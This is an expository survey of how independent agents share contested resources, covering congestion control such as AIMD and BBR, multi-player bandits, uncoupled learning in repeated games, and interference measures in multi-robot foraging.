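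Chiu and Jain recommended additive increase with multiplicative decrease. Each user adds a fixed amount to its rate while the link has room, and multiplies its rate by a fixed fraction, such as one half, when the link is overloaded. Suppose two users send at rates of 8 and 2, the link signals an overload whenever the total reaches 10, and each user adds 1 per step between overloads.

| Overload | Rates when it occurs | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
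|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 3 |
| Second | 7 and 4 | 3.5 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 6.5 and 5 | 3.25 and 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 6.25 and 5.5 | 3.125 and 2.75 | 0.375 |

Each halving also halves the gap, and the equal additions leave it unchanged, so the rates converge even though neither user knows that the other exists. Both parts of the rule are necessary. If the users subtracted 1 at each overload, they would go from 8 and 2 to 7 and 1 and back, always 6 apart. If they doubled their rates instead of adding to them, one would always send four times as much as the other.

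The total load never settles. It swings around the capacity, and larger steps bring it there sooner but make the swings wider. Chiu and Jain asked whether users should guess how many others there are. A run of "increase" signals may mean that a user has left, and a remaining user that guessed this could claim its larger share immediately. Chiu and Jain left the question open but noted that a wrong guess might make the system less stable.

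Their proof also assumes that all users receive the same feedback and respond to it at the same time. They warned that convergence is no longer certain when delays differ greatly. On the internet, delays vary between users, and many senders get their feedback only from lost packets.

### Musical chairs

A sender that can choose among several channels may be able to avoid other senders altogether. But channels differ in quality, and each sender has to find the good ones by trying them. Theorists call this a multi-player bandit problem. In each round, each of *N* players picks one of *K* channels, where *N* is less than *K*, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the channel. Players who pick the same channel get nothing and learn that they have collided.

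*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) solves this problem without any communication. In its Musical Chairs algorithm, each player first picks channels at random for a fixed number of rounds, *T*₀. During these rounds, it records the average reward from each channel and uses its own collisions to work out how many players there are. When *N* players pick at random from *K* channels, each player avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^(*N* − 1). With ten channels, a player that has been alone in 59 percent of rounds can conclude that there are six players, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

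The player then picks at random among the *N* best channels each round until it avoids a collision, and keeps that channel permanently. A player takes at most about 7.4 × *N* rounds on average to settle, or 44 rounds for six players. The assignment of channels is random, and the player on the sixth-best channel never moves to a better one.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the players miss compared with the best possible assignment of channels. With high probability, the players correctly rank the channels and count each other, and their expected regret is then at most *T*₀*N* + 2*e*²*N*². This bound does not depend on how long they play, because the collisions stop once everyone has settled. However, the guarantee can require a very long learning period, *T*₀. For ten channels, a gap of 0.05 in average reward between the worst channel worth using and the next one, and 95 percent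 confidence, the formula gives a *T*₀ of about 575,000 rounds. In simulations with six players and ten channels, Rosenski and colleagues used a learning period of 3,000 rounds, and regret stopped growing after that.

A permanent choice of channel becomes a problem if players come and go. A variant of the algorithm starts afresh at regular intervals, which requires a shared clock. Rosenski and colleagues compared it with an earlier method called MEGA, in which players keep exploring, but less and less often. Under MEGA, a newcomer may collide with the best channel's occupant at every attempt and so never learn how good the channel is. When the occupant leaves, the channel can stay empty for a long time. The variant's players, however, have to learn again after each restart. When a player joined or left at regular intervals, the variant outperformed MEGA over six million rounds but not in shorter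 runs.

Musical Chairs players know slightly more than Ethernet stations because each has an explicit count of the others, but they don't predict what any particular player will do. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) lists several later algorithms that use the same routine to spread players over separate channels.

### When players cannot tell a collision from bad luck

In a harder version of the problem, players see only their rewards. As *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information* (2020) explains, a reward of zero may mean either a collision or a bad draw. A positive reward still shows that the player was alone on the channel.

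Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018), in *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, gave the first guarantees for this case. In one of their algorithms, players still end up on separate channels among the best, and the expected regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so playing ten times as long adds a fixed amount. In their version of Musical Chairs, players try random channels for a set number of rounds, but the players must know in advance a lower bound on the average reward of the channels worth using. Without that bound, a player can't judge how many zero rewards in a row suggest that a channel is taken. Huang, Combes and Trinh (2021), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information*, removed this requirement.

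These results assume that each channel's average quality stays the same. If an adversary sets the rewards, being unable to observe collisions increases regret much more. In *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and colleagues (2019) found a strategy for two players who can't observe collisions whose regret grows as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. If the players can observe collisions, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of *T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 32,000 without the collision signal and 1,000 with it. For three players without the signal, it rises to 100,000. Observing collisions helps partly because players can use them to send each other information.

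### Senders that cannot hear each other

Listening before sending helps only if a sender can hear the transmissions that would interfere with its own. *MACA* (Karn, 1990) describes the standard case in which listening fails, taken from amateur packet radio. Station Y can hear both X and Z, but X and Z are out of each other's range. X listens, hears nothing and transmits to Y while Z is doing the same. The packets collide at Y, and neither sender can hear the collision. A station can also make the opposite error, waiting because it hears a distant transmission that would not have disturbed its own packet at the receiver.

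In Karn's remedy, X sends Y a short request, and Y replies with a short permission that Z can also hear, so Z keeps quiet. Requests can still collide, but they are brief, so these collisions waste little time. Wi-Fi includes an optional exchange of this kind. Wi-Fi devices also can't reliably detect other signals while transmitting, so they wait a random time before sending instead of relying on stopping once a collision has begun.

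### Users who do not back off

Back-off works for a station only if the others back off too. Metcalfe and Boggs pointed out that a station could "usurp the Ether" by not lengthening its waits as traffic grew. If one of two stations always has another packet ready and always transmits in the first free slot, the second will collide with it in that slot or find the cable busy in any later one. The second station can't get a packet through until the first has nothing left to send. Software in every station of the Xerox network prohibited this, so the network did rest on a social law, which limited how stations competed for the cable without fixing who could use it when.

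Additive increase with multiplicative decrease is just as easy to exploit. If the user with a rate of 8 in the earlier example ignores the overload signal and stays at 8, the other user's rate swings between 1 and 2 indefinitely. The guarantee for Musical Chairs also assumes that every player runs the algorithm. A player that has settled never leaves its channel, so if an outsider moves onto it, both get nothing. Rosenski and colleagues named greedy players as an open problem.

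Shares can become just as uneven when senders follow different rules, even if each rule is reasonable. Reno and Cubic, two widely used congestion rules, slow a sender down when packets go missing. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead estimates the path's capacity and shortest delay, and tries to keep just enough data in transit to fill the path. The original version, BBRv1, does not slow down in response to lost packets. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, ran BBR against both older rules on a research network. BBRv1 took more than its fair share when the queue at the shared link could hold few packets, and less when it could hold many.

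BBRv1 models the path but not the number of other flows, or streams of packets, using it. An earlier formula predicts that if the queue can hold eight times as much data as the path, one BBRv1 flow gets somewhat more than half the link, whether it competes with one Cubic flow or nine. Each of the nine would get about 5 percent. Sarpkaya and colleagues confirmed the formula for a single competitor. BBRv3, the 2023 version, responds to losses. It came close to a fair share when the queue was short, but Cubic dominated it when the queue was long.

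In April 2026, De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua ran nine flows at once, each with a different rule, over a Starlink satellite connection in Melbourne (*Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, 2026). The table gives BBRv3's median download rates, in megabits per second, from servers in six places.

| Server | BBRv3 alone | BBRv3 with eight rivals | Share of its rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 176.1 | 10.5 | 6% |
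| Mumbai | 197.2 | 11.5 | 6% |
| Sydney | 247.6 | 62.9 | 25% |
| São Paulo | 134.1 | 34.6 | 26% |
| Ohio | 180.4 | 47.2 | 26% |
| London | 157.1 | 46.1 | 29% |

An equal division would give each flow about 11 percent of the total. The percentages are only a rough guide to shares, because the satellite link's capacity varies and some other rules achieved higher rates than BBRv3 when running alone. Still, BBRv3 got far less than an equal share on two routes and far more on four. BBRv1 and LeoCC, a rule designed for satellites, got more than BBRv3 but resent many more packets on several routes. Cubic and three other cautious rules generally got less than BBRv3.

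Cubic can also have the advantage over BBR. In tests for *2BRobust* (2026), a study of BBR on virtual machines that get only part of a processor's time, Cubic took 60 to 75 percent of the link even when competing with a version of BBRv3 modified for such conditions. A sender can't tell from its own feedback alone whether its share is small because the link is crowded or because a rival follows a different rule.

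### Why the price of a collision matters

Collisions can be common even when transmitters back off. In Metcalfe and Boggs's model, when many stations are waiting, there are about seven collisions for every ten packets that get through. The cable can still be 98 percent efficient with long packets, because senders stop within microseconds and can resend the same data. The same collision rate would be catastrophic among cars, because trying again doesn't undo the damage from a crash.

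Backing off also works only if the loss is reversible. A sender keeps a copy of its packet until the receiver confirms it, so a collision only delays delivery. If an agent has overwritten another's only copy of a file, waiting a random time and retrying won't restore it. Repeated encounters matter too, because a sender adjusts its waits or its rate by trial and error, and an agent that meets another only once has no later attempt to improve.

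Backing off after collisions depends on a signal that arrives soon and indicates interference. The signal is weaker for robots that must infer interference from lost time, and for language-model agents that flood a job queue and see only that their own jobs are slow.

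## Players who do not know they have an opponent

A transmitter that backs off after a collision has at least detected another user of the channel. Economists have studied players with even less information, who play the same game repeatedly, see only what they earn each time, and may not realise that anyone else affects their earnings. These studies show how well agents can do without any model of each other.

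A learning rule is uncoupled if a player ignores the others' payoffs. The player may still watch what the others do and predict their actions. A rule is radically uncoupled if the player ignores the others' actions too and uses only its own payoffs, which rules out such predictions.

### A junction without signals

Suppose two drivers keep meeting at a junction with no signals, and each chooses whether to go or wait. The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

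| | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.6 |
| **First driver waits** | 0.6, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes at random half the time. Going then earns 1 or 0 with equal probability and waiting earns 0.4 or 0.6, so both choices average 0.5 and neither driver can gain by changing. But they crash in a quarter of their meetings and both wait in another quarter. A traffic light that favoured each driver half the time would give each an average of 0.8.

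Players in equilibrium can still interfere with each other, as the coin-tossing robots in the corridor do. Most of the theory of learning in games is about whether players reach an equilibrium, and showing that they do doesn't establish how often they crash.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a radically uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium. They illustrate it with a player who has a shelf of hats. Each hat holds the same number of tickets, and each ticket is marked with an action. If 70 of a hat's 100 tickets are marked "go", a player using that hat goes seven times in ten.

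1. The player uses one hat for a whole "day", which consists of many rounds of the game. In each round, it draws a ticket, takes the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. Now and then the telephone rings. While on the phone, the player ignores the hat and picks an action at random.
3. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action during the calls.
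4. If some action beat the hat by more than a small tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance of being the one. Otherwise it keeps the old hat for another day.

Suppose one driver's hat makes it go half the time, while the other driver goes nine times in ten. Going then earns the first driver 0.1 on average, waiting earns 0.58, and following the hat earns 0.34. The driver learns from the calls that waiting earned 0.24 more than the hat. This exceeds its tolerance of 0.05, so it changes hats without needing to know why waiting earned more. The new hat may be worse, but then the driver will probably change again.

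The rule combines inertia with random search. Because players keep their hats all day, their behaviour is steady enough for the others' averages to be informative. Random search stops them from chasing each other in circles, as the two robots in the corridor did when both predicted a repeat and switched sides. Eventually both players happen to hold hats that are close to an equilibrium. Neither then finds a clearly better action, so both usually keep their hats for a long time. They can't tell that they are near an equilibrium, and an unlucky day can make one of them change hats. The proof mainly has to show that players take much less time to find an equilibrium than to lose it again.

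The theorem covers every finite two-person game in which both players use regret testing. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an *ε*-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than *ε* by changing only its own strategy. For any *ε* above zero, the rule can be set so that, at any sufficiently late time, the players are in an *ε*-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The proof requires a finer tolerance for some games than for others. If players gradually tighten their settings, one schedule works for all two-person games with the same numbers of actions.

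Foster and Young left open whether the rule works in every game with three or more players. Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extended the rule to generic games with any number of players, which include almost every game. Their players occasionally change strategy even when they are satisfied. Over time they also lengthen their days, lower their tolerance and search mainly near their current strategies. They converge to a single equilibrium with probability one. In the remaining games, players can first add a little random noise to their own payoffs, which makes the game generic and leads them to a near-equilibrium. All these results also hold for players who see only their own payoffs.

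These players still depend on a designer. Germano and Lugosi point out that everyone must use the same settings and start each day at the same time, which takes some coordination. Foster and Young's two-player rule is less strict, since the players may change hats on different days and use different amounts of data.

### How long the search takes

Foster and Young give explicit settings that are sufficient for their proof. For the junction game with *ε* = 0.1, the least demanding are a tolerance of 1/4,800, hats with about 54,000 tickets, and one telephone call in about 77,000 rounds. A day then has to last about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a million rounds per second, each day would take about 21,000 years, and the drivers may need many days to find an equilibrium. Looser settings might work too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

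Adding players makes the search much longer, because they all need suitable strategies at the same time. If each has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a suitable strategy, two players succeed together once in 100 attempts on average, and ten players once in ten billion. Germano and Lugosi found that the number of rounds in their guarantee grows at least exponentially with the number of players and with the number of actions each has.

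The random actions can also cause crashes. Even when one driver has settled on going and the other on waiting, a telephone call can make the second driver go. If players who see only their payoffs stopped experimenting, they would no longer notice when a better option became available.

### What uncoupled players cannot do

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) examines a large class of rules under which players adjust their strategies smoothly and without randomness. Each adjustment depends only on everyone's current strategy and the player's own payoffs. The paper proves that no such rule always leads to a stable equilibrium, even in a family of very similar games that each have only one.

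One of their examples has three players in a circle, each with two actions, and each wants to choose differently from the next. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 drifts to choosing its first action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. These probabilities are the equilibrium of a slightly different game, so player 1 would have to stay at 0.51 in that game. The two games differ only in player 3's payoffs, and an uncoupled player's behavior doesn't depend on the others' payoffs, so player 1 also stays at 0.51 in the original game. The same argument applies to the other players, so none of them corrects its own drift, and the equilibrium can't be stable.

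These players know each other's strategies exactly, which is far more than regret testers know. But they do not know each other's payoffs, so they do not know why the others act as they do. Regret testing avoids the theorem because its players change strategy in random jumps.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, then allowed random moves and asked how much of the game's history players must use to reach a Nash equilibrium. Their players see everyone's actions, know their own payoffs and follow a fixed rule. In a pure equilibrium, each player always takes the same action.

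| What players base their next move on | Goal, with probability one | Can a rule guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| The last round | Settling on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one | No |
| The last two rounds | Settling on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one | Yes |
| Any fixed number of recent rounds | Strategies that converge to a near-equilibrium in every game | No |
| A memory of fixed size that they can update as they choose | Strategies that converge to a near-equilibrium in every game | Yes |

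Under the rule that uses two rounds, if no player changed its action between the rounds and a player's own action was a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Players therefore search at random until they happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and then keep playing it.

Remembering one round is enough in two-player games where each action has a single best response, such as the junction. A driver repeats its last action if that was the best response to what the other driver did, and otherwise tosses a coin. After a crash or a double wait, both toss coins. Half the time, one then goes and the other waits, and they repeat those actions from then on. This is much like backing off after a collision, and takes two tosses each on average instead of thousands of years. The rule is this fast because the drivers know their own payoffs and see what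 the other did, and because it doesn't have to work in every game.

The third row of the table is impossible because a short record can look the same in two games that require different behaviour. In a game whose only equilibrium requires a player to randomise, all the players will occasionally, by chance, repeat the same actions for long enough to fill their records. In another game, with the same payoffs for this player, those repeated actions may be the equilibrium. The player should randomise in the first game and repeat its action in the second, but it can't tell which game it is in. A player with an updatable memory can store the fact that its search has ended.

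Hart and Mas-Colell concluded that exhaustive experimentation is key to rules that reach equilibrium. Sensible restrictions on the search can prevent players from reaching it. In the circle game, players who merely avoid the currently worst action never converge to the equilibrium.

### When players try to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that even perfectly rational players can fail to predict each other from past actions, which might otherwise be a better approach than slow blind search. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, sets out the conditions. Before play begins, every payoff is drawn independently at random from a continuous range, and each player learns only its own. The players then repeat the game forever. They care somewhat less about later rounds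 than earlier ones, and always choose the plan that is exactly optimal given their forecasts. Their forecasting rules can't use the others' actual payoffs.

Under these conditions, there is a positive probability that at least one player never learns to predict the others, even by a lenient standard that requires only that the average squared error shrink to zero. Play also has a positive probability of never converging to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Using a more sophisticated forecasting method doesn't rule out either failure.

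Prediction is difficult because acting on a prediction can make it wrong. The opponent sees the action and may change its own behaviour in response. Foster and Young found that predicted and actual probabilities can differ substantially in a positive fraction of rounds, however long the game continues.

Prediction can still succeed. Two drivers who have settled into one going and the other waiting predict each other perfectly. Young also cites a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer that rational players do learn to predict each other and reach equilibrium if their forecasts never rule out anything that might happen. Players can tailor their forecasts to meet this condition if there are only finitely many possibilities for the opponent's payoffs, but it is hard to meet when the payoffs could lie anywhere in a range. Young considers the theorem's assumption that players don't know each other's payoffs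 more realistic than its other crucial assumption, that they optimise exactly, because there is little evidence that people do.

The theorem does not apply if players optimise only approximately. In hypothesis testing, which Foster and Young introduced in 2003, a player starts with a randomly chosen model of the opponent, such as "it goes nine times in ten". The player uses a smoothed best response to this model, mostly taking the best action but sometimes taking others. At random times, it starts recording the opponent's actions over a long period. It keeps the model if the recorded frequencies are within a set tolerance of it, and otherwise picks a new model at random. A driver with the nine-in-ten model would mostly wait, but would discard the model after seeing the other driver go only three times in ten.

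In any finite game, with a long enough record and a small enough tolerance, the players are in an *ε*-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of all rounds. Players who slowly tighten the test converge in probability to the set of equilibria. Each player has an explicit but crude model of its opponent, because it assumes the opponent chooses with fixed probabilities when the opponent is in fact testing hypotheses too.

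In both hypothesis testing and regret testing, players keep their behaviour steady for a long time, check whether something is wrong, and start again at random if it is. In hypothesis testing, a model of the opponent gives the player a different way to detect a problem, but the player still searches at random. The model also doesn't determine which equilibrium is reached at the junction, so drivers who model each other this way may still end up crashing in a quarter of their meetings.

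Some search rules favour that outcome. Hart and Mas-Colell noted that their procedures for finding mixed equilibria are more likely to settle on those with more randomness, because more sequences of random actions match them. For example, if two drivers choose at random whether to go or wait in each of ten meetings, the chance that each goes exactly five times is 63,504 times the chance that the first always goes and the second always waits.

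### Regret matching and the missing traffic light

The traffic light helps because it gives both drivers a common signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. At the junction, a driver with a green light earns 1 by going and would earn 0.4 by waiting. A driver with a red light earns 0.6 by waiting and would crash by going. Both therefore obey, and each needs to predict only that the other will obey the light.

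Players can approach such patterns without a light by using regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in 2000. In the simplest version, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by taking each action in every past round. This difference is the action's regret. The player then chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

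Suppose a driver went in five of ten meetings and waited in the other five, and the second driver went four times in each set of five. The first driver earned 1 from going and 2.8 from waiting, a total of 3.8. Always waiting would have earned it 5.6 and always going 2, so only waiting has positive regret, and it waits at the next meeting. If the regrets were instead 2 for waiting and 1 for going, it would wait with probability two thirds.

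To calculate its regrets, a player must know what payoffs its other actions would have brought. A driver who knows its own payoffs can work this out without seeing the other driver, because each of the four outcomes at the junction gives it a different payoff, so it can tell which one occurred. In other games, players who see only their own payoffs can estimate their regrets by occasionally acting at random, as regret testers do.

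If a player uses regret matching, their average regret doesn't stay above zero in the long run, whatever the others do. If everyone uses the rule, the record of their joint behaviour converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these, no player can gain by committing to one action before seeing the signal, which is a weaker condition than ordinary correlated equilibrium. A more detailed version of the rule compares actions separately for each action the player took, and leads to ordinary correlated equilibria. Germano and Lugosi point out that their procedure finds a Nash equilibrium far more slowly than uncoupled players can come close to a correlated equilibrium.

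Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in how players reach it. Players who use regret matching have no shared signal such as a traffic light, but their shared history can link their actions. However, the guarantee covers only long-run averages, and it allows a set of outcomes that includes bad ones.

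At the junction, the set contains the traffic light's pattern, the mixed equilibrium, and a pattern with even more crashes. Suppose a faulty light shows green to both drivers a third of the time, to only the first a third of the time, and to only the second a third of the time. When a driver sees green, the other driver also has green half the time. Going earns 0 if the other has green and 1 if not, while waiting earns 0.6 or 0.4. Both choices average 0.5, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. A driver who sees red should wait, because the other has green. The drivers therefore obey the faulty light and crash in a third of their meetings, compared with a quarter in the mixed equilibrium. They still earn slightly more, about 0.53 each, because they never both wait. Low regret and a higher average payoff therefore don't show that a group has reduced crashes, the kind of interference that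 matters most.

### Games that unfold over many situations

The junction is the same at every meeting, but on a longer drive each choice affects what happens next, and a Markov game describes this case. In each of *K* episodes, the players go through *H* steps, and their actions determine their rewards and the situation at the next step. In an uninformed Markov game, the learner sees the situation and its own reward, but not what its opponent does. The learner's regret is its total shortfall from some benchmark.

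A natural benchmark is the best single policy the learner could have followed throughout, judged in hindsight. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in the worst case, a learner needs at least on the order of 2^*H* episodes to come close to this benchmark, where *H* is the number of steps in each episode. For 30 steps, that is about a billion episodes. In the paper's example, the learner faces a combination lock with two choices at each step and gets a high reward only if every choice is right. The opponent scrambles the situations along the way so that they don't reveal whether the choices so far were correct, which leaves the learner to try combinations. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit comes from a lack of information.

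Tian and colleagues therefore used a lower benchmark, the minimax value, which is the most a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. At the junction this is 0.5. A driver who goes one time in six earns 0.5 on average whether the other goes or waits. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark grows as *K*^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the total regret over a million episodes is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so the learner can treat any number of other players as a single opponent.

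The minimax value is a modest target for agents that aren't hostile. It is no better than what drivers earn in the mixed equilibrium, and 0.3 less than they would earn with a traffic light. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding benchmark that considers only the policies the opponent actually used. At the junction, the benchmark is 1 if the other driver always waits and 0.6 if the other driver always goes. If the other driver waits in some episodes and goes in others, it falls to the minimax value of 0.5. The benchmark takes the opponent's policies as given, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the two would have taken turns if the learner had behaved differently.

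The algorithm restarts parts of its learning when the opponent seems to have changed. Over *K* episodes, its regret grows as the square root of *K* against an opponent with a fixed policy, or about 1,000 over a million episodes, and rises towards *K*^(2/3) as the opponent becomes more changeable. Changes increase regret partly because old experience hides them. If a situation causes no loss in 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000, its average loss is only 0.01. Forgetting faster would reveal the change sooner but leave less data for telling similar actions apart.

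In November 2026, the same researchers removed the penalty for changeable opponents. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm whose regret grows as the square root of *K* against any opponent, even one that picks its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's. The algorithm keeps many tables of predicted future losses, each with its own preferred actions, and gives more weight to tables whose predictions fit what happens. The tables predict the learner's losses, not the opponent's actions, so the learner still needs no model of the opponent. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of situations, and it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret.

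## Robots that measure how much others hinder them

A robot that collects objects in a shared area can measure how much other robots hinder it by timing how long it spends avoiding them, whereas players who see only their own payoffs may not notice that anyone is in the way. In this task, called foraging, robots search an area for objects and carry them to a collection point, usually called home. They crowd together there, and beyond a certain group size each extra robot can lower the group's total output. Researchers first used the time lost to avoiding others to compare designs, and later had robots adjust their behaviour in response to it.

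### Three ways to share the work

*Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers* (Goldberg and Mataric, 1997) uses interference to choose between ways of dividing a foraging task. Their later report, *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, compares three such designs. Four small robots searched an 11-by-14-foot enclosure for 27 metal pucks and carried those they found to one corner. A trial ended when they had delivered 14 pucks, and each design had five trials.

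In the homogeneous design, all four robots searched for pucks and delivered them independently. In the pack design, they took turns delivering. A robot that had found a puck stopped, listened for radio messages and announced that it was ready to deliver. It had to wait if another robot was already delivering or a higher-ranking one was also ready. In the caste design, three robots dropped their pucks at a line near the corner, and the fourth swept them home.

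| Design | Time to finish | Share of time spent avoiding | Collisions | Total distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 549 s | 27% | 16.4 | 475 ft |
| Pack | 1,081 s | 22% | 12.6 | 623 ft |
| Caste | 1,447 s | 32% | 20.0 | 1,227 ft |

The avoidance times include time spent avoiding walls. Goldberg and Mataric assumed that robots spent the same share of time on this in every design, so that any difference came from other robots. The share of time spent avoiding had a correlation of 0.995 with the number of collisions, though there were only three designs. A robot can therefore time its own avoidance as a substitute for counting collisions.

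The timer also leaves out time spent waiting, because a robot standing with its motors off doesn't count as avoiding. The pack design, whose robots waited this way, reduced collisions near home as intended, but the job took twice as long. Even with no rival, the radio routine took about 16 seconds per delivery. Goldberg and Mataric recommended the pack design where collisions might damage equipment and the homogeneous one where time or energy mattered more. They rejected the caste design, which was worst on all the measures in the table.

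### When more robots collect less

Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus simulated much larger groups in *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*. Groups of 1 to 30 robots had nine minutes to collect 40 pucks from a field about five metres square, with home in the middle. They compared eight ways of handling collisions and ran 100 trials for each method and group size. As a benchmark, they included robots that could drive through each other.

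The imaginary robots collected more pucks with every increase in group size, although each addition helped less than the last. Every other kind of group collected more pucks up to a certain size, then fewer as it grew further. Robots with no avoidance method did best in groups of three, which collected about 21 pucks, while groups of ten collected fewer than 9. Under a method called aggression, a robot close to another repeatedly chooses at random whether to push on or back away. Ten aggressive robots collected about 31 pucks, close to the 36 collected by ten imaginary robots, but larger groups of aggressive robots collected fewer.

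Aggressive robots often avoided touching each other, so a measure based on collisions would have missed most of their losses. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore counted all the time a robot spent preventing a collision, being in one or recovering from one, including false alarms. On average, this measure had a correlation of −0.94 with the number of pucks collected. One type of robot lost time even when it was alone, because it started a random walk whenever it seemed to be stuck, and sometimes it had only slowed down to pick up a puck.

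Part of the correlation is automatic, because a robot can't collect pucks while it is dodging. Removing the competition for space gave a better test of the cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted each puck as delivered as soon as a robot picked it up, so no robot had to go home. Adding robots then no longer reduced output under any method they tested. Lerman and Galstyan found the same contrast in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*. If robots only collect objects, total output keeps rising with group size, but if they must also bring the objects home, there is a best group size.

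### Adjusting to one's own losses

No avoidance method was best for every group size. Small groups did well with a slight swerve, which takes little time, while large groups needed a stronger response. Rosenfeld and colleagues combined two methods, so that a robot swerved when another came within two robot radii and switched to aggression within one radius. Robots using the combination collected more than robots using either method alone.

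Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus (2004), in *Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics*, let each robot adjust its method as it worked. In one version, robots back away from each other for a set number of time steps. The best fixed number was 50 for groups of up to 10 robots and 500 for groups of more than 20. An adaptive robot instead keeps a value, *V*, that sets how long it backs away. It lowers *V* a little at every step when no collision is imminent. When one is, it raises *V* by an amount that depends on how close the other robot is.

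Averaged over all group sizes, the adaptive robots collected 24.5 pucks, compared with 23.0 for the best fixed setting. In a second version, where *V* sets how long a robot stays stuck before it tries a random walk, the adaptive robots collected 19.2 pucks, compared with 17.6. *V* estimates crowding, like an Ethernet station's count of recent collisions, and contains no information about any particular robot. The designers still had to choose the step sizes by experiment, although many combinations worked about equally well.

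Dodging uses up a robot's fuel as well as its time. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues (2008), in *A Study of Mechanisms for Improving Robotic Group Performance*, used a combined coordination cost, a weighted sum of such losses. The robots estimated this cost independently and adjusted their methods to reduce it. They again outperformed robots with fixed methods, whatever the group size.

### Reacting too quickly

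Adjusting to crowding can go wrong when many agents react to the same information. For example, ten robots might share two charging stations, with seven at one and three at the other. If all seven robots at the busier station notice the imbalance and switch, all ten end up at the other station.

One remedy is inertia, the reluctance to change course that Rustogi and Singh studied in *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision*. At the charging stations, each of the seven robots could move with a probability of only 2/7. On average two would move, which is the number needed to make the stations equal, but the chance that exactly two move is about 32 percent. If a split of six and four is also good enough, the chance of success rises to about 80 percent, so patience works better when the task tolerates some imprecision.

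The charging stations also illustrate Rustogi and Singh's finding that extra knowledge can either help or hinder. Robots that always move to the emptier station rush there together when they learn of the imbalance. Patient robots can use the same information to work out how likely each should be to move.

### When one robot's gain is the group's loss

A robot that reduces its own losses may increase those of other robots. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) analysed when individual learning serves the group. They started from the effectiveness index, which Kaminka and colleagues introduced in 2010. If a robot spends time *A* on avoidance after a collision and then works undisturbed for time *P* until the next one, its index is *A*/(*A* + *P*), the share of time it lost. The robot uses reinforcement learning to choose the avoidance method that gives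 it the lowest index. It needs only a clock and a way to detect collisions.

Kaminka and Douchan first proved that the group's output falls linearly as the total share of time spent on avoidance rises. The proof assumes that robots' gains are proportional to the time they work undisturbed and that their running costs per second are constant. They then assumed that the outcome of a collision depends only on the methods the robots choose in it. In that case, the group does best by always repeating the combination of methods with the lowest sum of indices.

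But the robots may not find this combination if each minimises only its own index. Kaminka and Douchan give the example of robots trying to enter home while others are trying to leave. Those outside should back off, but they lose less time if they push forward. The following numbers illustrate the problem for one robot outside and three others.

| Choice | Own time avoiding | Own time working | Own index | Index of each other robot | Sum |
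|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward | 2 s | 8 s | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Back off | 5 s | 15 s | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A robot that looks only at its own index pushes forward, although this makes the sum almost four times as large.

Kaminka and Douchan's remedy is the aligned effectiveness index, which is the sum of all the robots' indices minus what the sum would be if the robot were absent. The robot's choice doesn't affect the subtracted part, so changing that choice changes its aligned index and the sum by the same amount. If the robots improve their choices one at a time, they reach a combination that no single robot can improve for the group by changing its own choice. A better combination may still exist, but several robots would have to switch together to reach it.

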